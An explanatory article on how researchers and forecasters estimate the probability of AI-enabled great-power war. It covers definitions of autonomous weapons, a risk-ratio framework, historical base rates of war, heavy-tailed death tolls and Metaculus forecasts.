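# The probability of AI-enabled war involving autonomous weapons: estimates, grounds and limits

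## What a probability of AI-enabled war refers to

AI-enabled war is armed conflict in which artificial intelligence helps start, direct or carry out the fighting. Armed forces use AI to guide drones, search images for targets and suggest plans to commanders, and some weapons can now attack without a further human command. Researchers, forecasters and charitable funders have asked how much this technology raises the chance of a large war between states, especially between nuclear powers such as the United States, China and Russia. Several have given numerical estimates of the chance of such a war, or of some part of the answer.

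Estimates of the probability of AI-enabled war are hard to compare. One may be the chance of any war between major powers before 2050, another the chance that a war kills a tenth of humanity, and a third a guess at how much AI adds to either chance.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition, quoted in full in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The department's definition also covers weapons that an operator watches and can override, provided they can select and engage targets without the operator's input.

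Russia has reportedly had an autonomous weapon, the V2U, in the field since February 2025. The V2U is a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, it can use its own sensors and software to find, choose and strike a target even where jamming has cut the radio link. The description of the V2U as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, and Ukraine is at war with Russia.

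The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone that an officer sends against one tank formation she has identified fits this definition. If she instead tells the drone to attack any armoured vehicles it finds in a valley, the software selects the targets. The chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons made the same distinction in 2026, according to an automatic UN transcript.

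Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on whether the test is what it could do or what soldiers let it do. The American company Anduril makes drones, the Altius 600 and 700, that can recognise and track targets and coordinate an attack among themselves. In a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. The drones are therefore not autonomous weapons if the test is how soldiers use them, but they plausibly are if the test is capability. The UN group leans towards capability. Its *Rolling text* (2025) covers systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target", and the chair told delegates that a system's purpose or primary function does not decide whether the definition covers it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) opposes any narrowing of the later draft, and its *Working paper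 submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes that draft's definition as workable.

A broad test also means that autonomous weapons already existed in the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar emitters by itself. Governments have yet to agree on rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which the expert group meets, gave themselves two years to draft an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

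An AI decision-support system is software that proposes targets, assessments or courses of action to people who decide. The uses listed by the ICRC include advising on whom or what to attack, advising on whom to detain and for how long, and predicting what an adversary will do next. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that puts military data on a digital map and speeds up the choice of targets. Every US combatant command had it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

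The boundary between the two categories may shift. The Pentagon maintains that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. But in the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026, it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

### Three claims under one name

The probability of AI-enabled war depends on whether the term means a war in which the belligerents use AI, a war that AI makes deadlier, or a war that would not have happened without AI.

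The probability of a war in which the belligerents use AI is the probability of a war multiplied by the probability that they use AI in it. For major powers, the second probability must already be close to one. The United States has Maven in all its commands, and AI has been used in the fighting in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. If a forecaster puts the chance of a great-power war in the next decade at 10% and the chance that AI is used in such a war at 95%, the combined probability is 9.5%. That figure depends almost entirely on the forecast of war, and would barely change if AI had no influence on whether states fight.

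Causation is a much stronger claim. If the United States and China went to war over Taiwan and both flew autonomous drones, but would have fought anyway, AI would be involved in the war without being a but-for cause of it. AI could also be a but-for cause of a war in which no autonomous weapon fires a shot. The World Economic Forum (2018) published a discussion of systems that combine drone feeds, satellite data and social media posts into a complete picture of an adversary's weapons. A government that fears such a system might conclude that it is about to lose its ability to strike back, and attack while it still can.

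Much of the public debate concerns weapons and targeting. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, argue that this leaves out AI's role in the decision to go to war, which could take two forms. If a state delegates its self-defence to a machine, an automated reply to a cyber attack or an encounter between two autonomous submarines could start hostilities that no leader chose. Alternatively, leaders might trust a decision-support system's prediction or recommendation too much. Erskine and Miller expect existing systems to soon contribute more directly to such decisions, but this forecast does not cover how many wars the systems would start or prevent.

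Wars usually have several causes, such as disputed territory, shifts in power and misjudgement. AI could therefore be present in every great-power war of the next thirty years but be a but-for cause of very few of them. Whether it would cause so few has to be established from evidence, because it doesn't follow from the definition.

The claim that AI makes wars deadlier falls between the other two. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* has a category for wars "caused or worsened by AI technologies", which is reasonable in a list of dangers but awkward in a forecast. The category includes a war that breaks out for reasons unrelated to AI and then kills five times as many people because of AI. In that case AI has raised the probability of a very large war but not the probability of war. To separate the two probabilities, a forecaster has to specify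 how large a war must be before it counts.

### Thresholds and time horizons

Forecasters define an event in resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether it has happened. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, collects several forecasting questions and their answers from 2023. Most come from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. The forecasts are old, but the rules show how much the word "war" can cover.

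| Event | What has to happen | A forecast that uses the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate war | At least 1,000 battle deaths | United States against Russia, before 2050: 20% (June 2023) |
| Great-power war | Any two of the ten largest military spenders are at war: by formal declaration, or with territory under occupation and at least 250 casualties, or because media sources describe them as "at war" | Median year: 2048 (March 2023) |
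| World war | Countries with over 30% of world GDP or over half the world's population take part, and more than 10 million people die | Before 2050: 20% (March 2023) |
| Global catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | A threshold in surveys of experts |

Under the Metaculus rule, "great-power war" can be an easier condition to meet than "1,000 battle deaths", although it sounds more serious. China and India are both among the largest military spenders, so if one of them occupied a disputed ridge and 250 soldiers were killed or wounded, the clash would count as a great-power war even if it ended well short of 1,000 deaths.

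The death tolls at the other end of the table are far larger than those of most wars. The median interstate war since 1816 killed about 8,000 people in battle, according to the dataset that 80,000 Hours uses. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive, including civilians. Today, 10% of humanity is more than 800 million people. A forecaster can therefore consistently think that great-power war is quite likely and that a global catastrophe from war is very unlikely.

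A median forecast is the middle one, with half the forecasters giving a higher number and half a lower one. When the question asks for a date, as with the median year in the table, the median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Metaculus users, taken together, therefore gave about even odds to a great-power war by 2048. They gave 20% to a world war with 10 million deaths before 2050. The second probability is less than half the first over almost the same period, probably mostly because the second event is so much bigger. Different people may have answered the two questions, so the gap does not measure how often forecasters expect a great-power war to grow into a world war.

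Changing the time horizon has as large an effect. On the same great-power question, the users gave 25% by 2031, 50% by 2048 and 75% by 2088. These figures all belong to one forecast, which could be accurately reported as either a one-in-four or a three-in-four chance, as long as the year was given.

### The risk ratio

Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropic donors, calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier", meaning that they could make existing dangers, such as great-power war, more likely. The risk ratio, r, quantifies this effect as the probability of war with a given use of AI divided by the probability without it.

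Write P0 for the probability of war without AI. The probability with AI is P0 × r, and the probability that AI adds is the difference between them:

**P0 × (r − 1)**

Suppose the probability of war without AI, P0, is 10% a decade, and AI multiplies it by a factor r. If r is 1.1, the probability rises to 11%, so AI adds one percentage point. If r is 2, AI adds ten points. If r is 0.9, AI reduces the probability by one point, because it prevents more wars than it causes.

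If r = 1.1 and AI is used in practically every major war, the chance of a war in which the belligerents use AI is about 11%, but AI adds only 1 percentage point to the chance of war. Treating the full 11% as the risk from AI overstates AI's contribution elevenfold.

The formula gives a net figure. Suppose AI would cause a war in 3% of possible decades and prevent one in another 2%. The added probability is one percentage point, but the chance that AI is a but-for cause of a war is 3%. The two figures are equal only if AI never prevents a war that would otherwise have happened.

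The formula also can't be applied directly to published forecasts, because P0 is the probability of war in a world without AI, and nobody forecasts for that world. People who predict war before 2050 know that AI exists and have presumably allowed for it, so their number is closer to P0 × r. AI's part of a published probability P is therefore P × (1 − 1/r). If r is 2, AI's part of the 20% forecast for a world war is 10 percentage points. Mistaking the 20% for P0 would give 20 points.

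Like the probability, the ratio applies to one threshold and one horizon. Suppose that without AI, a great-power war has a 10% chance of starting in a decade and, once started, a 10% chance of killing more than 10 million people, so the probability of a war that large is 1%. If AI multiplies the chance of a war starting by 1.1 and the chance of it growing that large by 1.5, the ratio for a war that large is 1.1 × 1.5 = 1.65, and the probability rises to 1.65%. Most of the increase comes from AI making wars deadlier, which a ratio for the outbreak of war alone would not measure.

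The ratio r depends on the time horizon. If AI raises a steady annual risk of war from 2% to 2.2%, r is 1.1 for one year. Over ten years, AI raises the chance of at least one war from 18.3% to 19.9%, so r is 1.09. Over eighty years, it raises the chance from 80.1% to 83.1%, and r falls to 1.04 because a war was already likely without AI. An r estimated for a year or a single crisis will therefore not apply unchanged to a century.

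Forecasters could try to estimate r with conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event on the assumption that another has occurred. A platform might ask how likely the United States and China are to fight by 2040 if both have deployed autonomous weapons by 2030, and then ask the same question on the assumption that they have not. Dividing the first answer by the second would give an estimate of r, but it would probably be too high. States that expect a war buy weapons, so a world with more autonomous weapons is also likely to have more hostility, which would raise the chance of war with or without the weapons.

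A forecasting question that asks whether AI will cause a war is hard to resolve. A judge can count battle deaths or check whether a government has declared war, but to rule that AI was a but-for cause, the judge would have to know whether the war would have happened without it. Historians still argue over that kind of question about the outbreak of war in 1914.

This is largely why most published numbers cover only part of the question. The 80,000 Hours estimate of about one in three for a great-power war before 2050 includes wars from every cause, and AI is one of many considerations behind it. A forecast of deaths once a war has begun concerns only severity. An experiment in which officers or language models play through a simulated crisis may help estimate r, but only for that crisis and that use of AI. Deriving the probability that AI adds from any of these requires estimating the missing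 quantity, P0 or r, and for r in particular the estimate rests mostly on judgement.

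## Base rates from the history of war

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, and forecasters use it as a starting probability. The usual figure for great-power war is two a century. 80,000 Hours takes it from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who relied on counts by Jack Levy and Joshua Goldstein that go back about five hundred years. Almost all of that period predates AI, so a rate drawn from it should be closer to P0, the probability of war without AI, than present-day forecasts are.

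### From a frequency to a forecast

Two wars a century is an average of 2% a year. The simplest model assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one year's outcome has no influence on the next. The chance of a year without war is then 0.98, and the chance of at least one war in n years is:

**1 − 0.98ⁿ**

A constant 2% annual risk of great-power war comes to 18% over ten years and 78% over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. If the great powers have not fought each other since 1945, the same model gives that outcome a probability of 0.98 to the power of 81, or about 19%. This is a reason to doubt the 2% figure, but a fairly weak one.

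The 2% depends on Levy's count of "general wars", which involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and kill more than 1,000 soldiers per million people. He found ten in five centuries. When he compared seven studies by different scholars, the average was 1.5 a century, though one left out the Second World War. At 1.5% a year, the chance of war is 14% over ten years and 67% by 2100, and the chance of 81 years of peace is 29%.

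General wars are also only some of the wars between great powers. The Crimean War and the Franco-Prussian War both set great powers against each other without involving two-thirds of them. 80,000 Hours considers the chance of a war with at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side, and the historical rate of such wars should be higher than Levy's. If it was four a century and stayed the same, the chance of a war in the next ten years would be 34%. But the chance of 81 years without one would have been less than 4%, which makes a constant rate hard to believe. A higher historical rate therefore also strengthens the evidence that something changed in 1945.

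The count of zero depends on how the Korean War is classified. Chinese and American soldiers fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, so it was a great-power war if China, which had just come out of a civil war, was a great power at the time. If Korea counts, the 81 years contain one great-power war instead of none. At 2% a year, the probability of one or fewer in that period is 52%, so this record would not be surprising.

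Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event from a short record by adding one to the number of events and two to the number of trials, then dividing the first by the second. With no great-power war in 81 years, the estimate for next year is (0 + 1)/(81 + 2), or about 1.2%. If China is judged to have been a great power in 1950, the Korean War counts as well, and the estimate doubles to 2/83, or 2.4%, which is above the historical rate.

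Under Laplace's rule, each further year of peace also lowers the estimate for later years. With the Korean War left out, the chance of war is therefore 11% over ten years and 47% by 2100, whereas a fixed 1.2% a year would give 59% by 2100. The rule's weakness here is that it leaves out everything before 1945, which makes sense only if the world wars and the centuries before them are no longer much of a guide to today's risk. Researchers disagree about whether they are.

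### Whether war has become rarer since 1945

Scholars call the period since the Second World War the long peace. The best-known argument that it reflects a real change is Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Pinker measures the deaths in a conflict against the world population at the time, using historical records that in some cases span thousands of years. On this measure, violence has declined over the long run, and war between great powers has become much less likely.

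80,000 Hours lists nuclear deterrence, democracy, trade and international institutions as possible causes of the peace. Trade seems too weak to explain much of it. The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated that moving a pair of countries from very low to very high economic interdependence cuts the risk of a deadly dispute by about a third, and world trade was at a record high just before war broke out in 1914. Democracies almost never fight each other, but the Soviet Union was not a democracy and neither is China. Nuclear deterrence is the most plausible cause because it applies to the states whose peace needs explaining. It doesn't always prevent war, since India and Pakistan fought a small one in 1999 when both had nuclear weapons.

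In *Only the Dead* (2019), Braumoeller argued that war has not declined. He used the Correlates of War data, an academic record of wars and lesser military disputes since 1816, to measure how often states that could fight each other exchanged fire. He then used an algorithm to find the years when this rate shifted by more than chance would explain. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any period since 1816 apart from the world wars. The rate fell around the end of the Cold War, but only to about the level of the late nineteenth century. But his test would probably miss a change confined to great powers, because only two of about fifty interstate wars a century are great-power wars.

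In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset focused on large wars and tested whether chance could have produced the long peace if the risk of war had never changed. He used the 95 interstate wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths that began between 1823 and 2003. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers, which puts it in the top quarter. He then generated thousands of alternative histories by keeping the year each war began and replacing its death toll with one drawn at random from the 95 real ones. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) explains the test more fully.

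In the historical record, 19 large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. But 62% of Clauset's simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as 1940 to 2003, and 11% contained a period comparable to 1914 to 1939, which had ten large wars.

Clauset estimated that large wars would have to keep starting at the slower post-war pace for another 100 to 140 years before the peace counted as a trend, rather than something a constant risk of war could plausibly produce. Even if no large war had started after 2003, that point would have come only a few decades sooner. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since killed far more than 26,625 soldiers, Clauset's threshold for a large war.

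The 62% figure is less damaging to Pinker than it looks, because it is the chance of a long peace occurring anywhere in 181 years of history. Someone who had picked out 1945 for an independent reason, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons, would ask only about the wars since then. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports 38 interstate wars since 1946 in the Correlates of War data. If each had a one-in-four chance of being large, the average would be nine or ten large wars, and the chance of five or fewer would be only about 6%. This rough calculation suggests that the data give some support to a decline. Clauset does not rule one out, but he concludes that any change in the risk of large wars after 1945 cannot have been dramatic.

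*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers a much longer period, with 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The dataset includes civil wars and some mass killings by governments, among them Stalin's and Mao's, as well as wars between states. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. Because the gaps are so long and irregular, sixty years without such a conflict is not unusual.

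Cirillo and Taleb also tested whether large conflicts since 1500 have arrived at a steady average rate. If they have, the waiting times between them should follow an exponential distribution, and each conflict should be equally likely to fall in any period of the same length. The data fit both predictions. In a later survey, *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo wrote that "a relative peace of a few decades means nothing statistically". That is too strong, because even an inconclusive run of peace should shift a forecaster's confidence somewhat.

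Part of the disagreement arises because Pinker divides deaths by world population. The population has grown so much that this almost always makes violence appear to fall, even if wars are as frequent and as large as ever. Clauset objects that the method treats every person on earth as an equal contributor to every war, which implies that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. The objection seems right for estimating the chance that a war breaks out, and absolute numbers are the better measure there. But the share of the population killed is the relevant measure for a threshold such as the death of 10% of humanity.

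A flaw in the Correlates of War data could hide a real decline in war of the kind Pinker describes. For the years before 1920, the project counts a state only if it had at least 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with both Britain and France. Its list for 1816 therefore has 23 states, almost all of them European, while a dataset with looser rules has 135. Europe was unusually peaceful in the decades after Napoleon, so Braumoeller and Clauset are to some extent comparing a peaceful part of the nineteenth-century world with the whole of the twentieth-century world.

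### Giving weight to both views

Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, had earlier based a forecast on this dispute. He compared a constant-risk hypothesis, under which the chance of a great-power war is 2% a year, with a durable-peace hypothesis, under which that chance fell by 80% after 1945, to 0.4% a year. Setting aside how long the peace had lasted, he gave constant risk a probability of 65% and durable peace 35%.

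Clare then took account of the 77 years of peace up to 2022. A peace that long has a probability of 21% under constant risk and 73% under durable peace. Multiplying these figures by the starting probabilities of the two hypotheses gives 0.137 and 0.257, so the probability of constant risk falls from 65% to 0.137/0.394, or 35%. Weighting the two forecasts by the updated probabilities, he arrived at a 45% chance of a great-power war in the following 77 years. Starting from 80% for constant risk gave 55%, and starting from 40% gave 35%.

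The table compares the models, all of them calculated from 2026.

| Model | Chance next year | Next ten years | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, two wars a century | 2% | 18% | 78% |
| Constant risk, 1.5 wars a century | 1.5% | 14% | 67% |
| Laplace's rule, Korea left out | 1.2% | 11% | 47% |
| Laplace's rule, Korea included | 2.4% | 21% | 73% |
| Clare's two hypotheses | 0.9% | 9% | 43% |

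Clare's result depends heavily on the 80% reduction, which is his own judgement. He also left the Korean War out of his calculation, although he regards it as the last direct war between great powers. Including it would have moved his odds back towards constant risk.

### How deadly wars become

Most wars are small compared with the worst ones. 80,000 Hours puts the average interstate war in the Correlates of War data at 334,000 battle deaths, about forty times the median. The Second World War accounts for about half of the battle deaths in the record. Statisticians call this kind of distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme cases are rare but far more common than in a bell curve.

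Clauset fitted a power law to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. In a power law, the probability of a war with exactly x deaths is proportional to x raised to a negative power, which he estimated at −1.53. Forecasters usually want the probability of a war with at least x deaths. To get it, one adds up the probabilities of all the larger wars, which raises the exponent by one:

**P(at least x deaths) ∝ x^(−0.53)**

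A war at least ten times deadlier is therefore about 3.4 times rarer (10^0.53), and one at least a hundred times deadlier is about 11 times rarer. Using 1.53 instead of 0.53 as the exponent would give a factor of 34 for each tenfold increase and make huge wars seem far less likely than they are. Lewis Fry Richardson, the British meteorologist who first proposed this pattern in the 1940s, had estimated a factor of three.

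Cirillo and Taleb's data give a similar result. At the top of the range, each tenfold increase in deaths makes a conflict about 4.6 times rarer. Taken literally, both estimates imply an infinite average death toll. A war can't kill more people than exist, so Cirillo and Taleb capped their distribution at the world population. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people today, the resulting average was about twice the average in the historical record. Wars can therefore probably be worse than any recorded so far.

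Escalation partly explains why wars vary so much. Clauset and colleagues took estimates of annual battle deaths in wars fought between 1946 and 2008 and divided each year's deaths by the previous year's. They found that deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold, or even a hundredfold, as to fall by the same factor. Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, but interstate wars did not. The evidence on interstate wars is thin, with only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 conflicts.

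The power law is least reliable for the largest wars, which matter most. 80,000 Hours notes that other distributions fit the same wars about as well, and most of them make a war much larger than the Second World War less likely. There have been too few very large wars to tell which distribution is right. Clauset's estimate of a 43% chance per century of a war as deadly as the Second World War has the same weakness. Only one of the 95 wars in his data was that large, and combining that one case with his rate of about 52 new wars a century gives almost the same figure.

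### Clare's estimates for this century

Clare put the chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War this century at about 10%, and the chance of a war that causes human extinction at about 1%. He assumed that a new interstate war starts every two years if the risk of war is constant, and a fifth as often if peace is durable. For the death tolls, he used Braumoeller's power law, which gives any one war a 1-in-200 chance of killing about 30 million soldiers, nearly twice as many as the Second World War.

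If the risk of war stays constant, about 38 wars would be expected over 77 years, with an 18% chance that at least one is that large. If peace is durable, the figures fall to about eight wars and a 4% chance. Weighting the first scenario at 35% and the second at 65% gives roughly 8%, which Clare treated as support for an estimate on the order of 10%. With the 1-in-95 chance from Clauset's data that any one war matches the Second World War, the same weights would give about 17%.

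Under Braumoeller's power law, each war has a 3-in-10,000 chance of causing 8 billion battle deaths. Clare doubled this chance because wars also kill civilians, so a war could kill everyone with far fewer battle deaths. Under durable peace, he then halved it, reasoning that nuclear-armed states avoid escalating small clashes. The weighted result is just under 1%.

This extrapolates far beyond the data, in which no war comes within a factor of 100 of killing everyone. A power law also doesn't include who is fighting or why, although a border clash between China and India is much more likely to grow into a catastrophe than one between Belize and Guatemala. Leaders would also have strong reasons to stop before the last survivors died. Clare later came to think that the simple extrapolation's estimate of 1.5% over a hundred years was too high.

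In the 80,000 Hours profile he therefore added a second method. He started from an estimate that nuclear weapons have a 0.01% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and attributed half of that to great-power conflict. He then assumed the same 0.005% for each of four other dangers: biological weapons, AI, future weapons and conventional war. The total is 0.025%, and his published range for an extinction-level war runs from there to 1%, which is forty times as high. The 0.005% for AI is an assumption made for simplicity, with no separate evidence behind it.

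Clare also guesses that a war that kills 800 million people is about three times as likely as one that kills 8 billion. If so, his range implies a 0.08% to 3% chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity.

### Early-warning models

Some researchers forecast conflict over months instead of decades. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, predicts how many people will die in armed conflict in each country each month, up to three years ahead. Such forecasts can help aid agencies and governments decide where to send food or diplomats.

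Conflict-forecasting models are of little use for estimating the chance of a great-power war by 2050. Even if the risk is constant, the chance of one within three years is only 6%. The models are also trained mostly on civil wars, which far outnumber wars between states, and there is no recent great-power war to include in their data. Such a model will assign a high risk to a country where people are already fighting, but a low risk to the United States and China, which are at peace, until shortly before a war. Once a war has begun, a tenfold rise in deaths within a year is common enough to make the war's final size very hard to predict.

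### Wars the data do not contain

Clauset's record of interstate wars ends in 2003, the yearly battle-death data end in 2008, and Cirillo and Taleb's list ends in 2015, a decade before Russia reportedly fielded the V2U. None of these datasets contains a war in which both sides widely used AI, let alone one between great powers, so they can help estimate P0 but not the risk ratio.

The rate of large wars in Clauset's data looks constant across two centuries that brought machine guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons, which he calls a mystery. This is weak evidence that AI will make little difference, because the data could not have revealed a moderate change. There were 24 large wars in 181 years, or about four every thirty years. If AI doubled the rate, there would be about eight in thirty years, and the old rate would produce at least that many by chance about 5% of the time. So it would take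 roughly three decades of more frequent large wars to establish that the risk had doubled. A 10% increase would take well over a thousand years to detect.

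## Forecasting platforms and professional forecasters

Forecasts of future wars can take AI into account, unlike historical base rates. Metaculus users have forecast the spread of autonomous weapons and the chance of war between major powers, but very few of their questions connect the two.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

On a yes-or-no question, each Metaculus user enters a probability, and the site publishes the median as its "community prediction". By November 2024, 53 people had answered the user Wombat's question, *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict*. Slaughterbots are small drones that find and kill people without human control, and the name comes from a 2017 campaign film. The median answer was 68% and the mean was 62.7%.

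A median stops a few extreme answers from moving the result, but for unlikely events it can also hide a minority who are much more worried than the rest. By late 2024, 36 people had answered the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means roughly an AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The median answer was 10% but the mean was 13.5%, so some forecasters must have given numbers well above 10%.

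When a Metaculus question asks for a date, each user assigns probabilities to the possible dates. Metaculus then shows the median and the two quartiles, which are the dates by which the event is forecast to have a 25% and a 75% chance of happening.

Metaculus scores its users once the outcomes are known and uses the scores to calculate the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people with better records. For some projects it recruits Pro Forecasters from the top 2% of its users. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, took the unweighted median of these professionals' answers because Metaculus already had strong evidence that each of them was well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

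### Forecasts about autonomous weapons

In 2025, seventeen people had answered a Metaculus question about when a member of the G-20, a group of large economies, would field fully autonomous lethal weapons. Their median forecast was May 2031, with quartiles of April 2029 and July 2037. They gave a 7.4% chance that it would not happen until after January 2050. By October, the median had moved to April 2031, still with 17 forecasters.

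The event may already have happened by the time the question opened in May 2025. Russia belongs to the G-20 and had reportedly fielded the V2U three months earlier. A Vision of Humanity article on the 2026 Global Peace Index lists the V2U and other fully autonomous combat drones among the weapons Russia has fielded. Forecasters who chose 2031 may doubt such reports, define "fully autonomous" more strictly, or expect governments to take years to admit what their weapons do. The median is therefore weak evidence about when autonomous weapons will reach the battlefield.

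One way to avoid this ambiguity is to require an official admission. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone to identify* (2021) used the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon and required a statement by someone with the authority to make it, so a secret or disputed attack would not have counted. Its background notes mention the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that a UN report placed in Libya, though it was unclear whether a person was controlling it. An administrator later voided the question, so its forecasts cannot be scored.

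Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026) reports that the Metaculus question *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?* resolved "no" in January 2025. The 124 forecasters had a median of 38%, and half of them were between 25% and 64%. The outcome is only weak evidence against the forecasters, since events with a 38% chance should fail to happen 62% of the time. Founders Pledge describes the outcome as close and mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto Russian soldiers' faces and fires, though killing a soldier at the front isn't usually called an assassination.

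Forecasters were less accurate on another question. In *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge not to*, the user Anthony (2018) asked how many of the top 10 AI companies would promise not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The 96 forecasters expected about six, and the answer was two.

Forecasters on Metaculus think the United States is unlikely to sign a treaty banning autonomous weapons by the start of 2031. In October 2025, 48 people forecasting on *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) put the chance at 5%. The figure had been 11% in late 2024. If they are right, anyone estimating the risk of war over the next few years should assume that no treaty will bind the United States to give up these weapons.

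The Metaculus forecast for slaughterbots rose from 68% in November 2024 to 80% in October 2025, when the question had 59 answers. Founders Pledge found it at 75% in 2026. An 80% chance by 2035 would mean about 16% a year if the risk were the same every year. The question excludes deaths in military conflicts, so this is a forecast of terrorism, crime or repression. It suggests that forecasters expect autonomous weapons to become cheap and widely available, but it could come true without changing the chance of war between states.

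### Forecasts of war between major powers

Metaculus has several questions on conflict between the United States and China, with very different thresholds. *Will armed conflicts between the United States and the People's Republic of* (Metaculus, 2021) requires only 100 deaths. *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021) covers a war, as does *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (Metaculus-Partners and AlyssaStevens, 2021) for Russia. The largest event is in Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, which requires more than 10 million deaths and wide participation. *When will World War Three start?*, a question on another site, copies the Metaculus rules. It lists one test of a country's participation as whether its forces have directly killed at least 1,000 people.

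| Event | Latest forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| US–China conflict with at least 100 deaths, before 2050 | 49% (November 2025) | 87 |
| Active warfare between the US and China, before 2027 | 2.5% (November 2025) | 294 |
| US–China war, before 2035 | 15% (November 2025) | 575 |
| US–China war, before 2050 | 15% (November 2025) | 60 |
| US–Russia war, before 2050 | 10% (October 2025) | 406 |
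| World war, before 2050 | 22% (September 2026) | about 3,300 |

The forecasts give a 15% chance of a US–China war before 2035 and the same chance before 2050, which would mean there is no risk from 2035 to 2050. The forecasters probably don't believe that. Different people answered the two questions, and nobody has to make the answers agree. If the annual risk is constant, a 15% chance by 2035 implies about 35% by 2050, while a 15% chance by 2050 implies only 6% by 2035. Estimates for either date can therefore differ by more than a factor of two, depending on which question is used.

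The gap between 49% for 100 deaths and 15% for war is easier to explain. A commenter on *War Between the US and China*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that 100 deaths is far below what people mean by a war. The commenter argued that many of the possible conflicts would kill between 100 and 25,000 people, because war deaths are heavy-tailed. Under Clauset's power law, a conflict becomes 3.4 times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, so a 49% chance of 100 deaths would mean about a 14% chance of 1,000. The close match with 15% may be a coincidence, since Clauset fitted his curve only to wars with more than 7,000 battle deaths.

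Taiwan seems to account for most of the risk of a deadly US–China conflict. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 70% chance to a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths before 2050, and a 75% chance that allies would then give Taiwan direct military support. Multiplying the two gives 53%, close to the 49% for a deadly US–China conflict. The events differ, because the ally might not be the United States and its forces might not fight China's.

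The same users think conflict with China is very unlikely over short periods. They gave a probability of 0.5% in Metaculus' *Before October 1, 2024, will there be an armed forces death in* (2024), which covered clashes between China and Taiwan, the United States, the Philippines or Japan over three months and resolved "no". The forecast for a China–Taiwan conflict with 100 deaths before 2026 fell from 8% in December 2024 to 1% eleven months later as the deadline approached. Success on questions like these is weak evidence of how well people forecast a rare war decades away.

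The forecast probability of a world war rose from 20% to 22% in the spring of 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). Metaculus' *If there is a WW3, what longitude will it start in?* showed it at 31% among related questions in autumn 2024. It had fallen to 25% on Metaculus by June 2026 and to 22% by September.

The 22% forecast made in 2026 is more pessimistic than the 22% forecast made in 2022, because less time remains before 2050. Spread evenly over the remaining years, it amounts to a risk of about 1.1% a year, compared with 0.9% for the April 2022 forecast and 1.5% for the autumn 2024 forecast.

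Metaculus users can post factors they think make an event more or less likely, and those listed as raising the chance of a world war include "AGI/ASI coming soon" (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people). So at least some forecasters have AI in mind, but the 22% doesn't show how much they add for it. AI accounts for 2 of the 22 percentage points if it multiplies the risk by 1.1, and about 7 if it multiplies the risk by 1.5.

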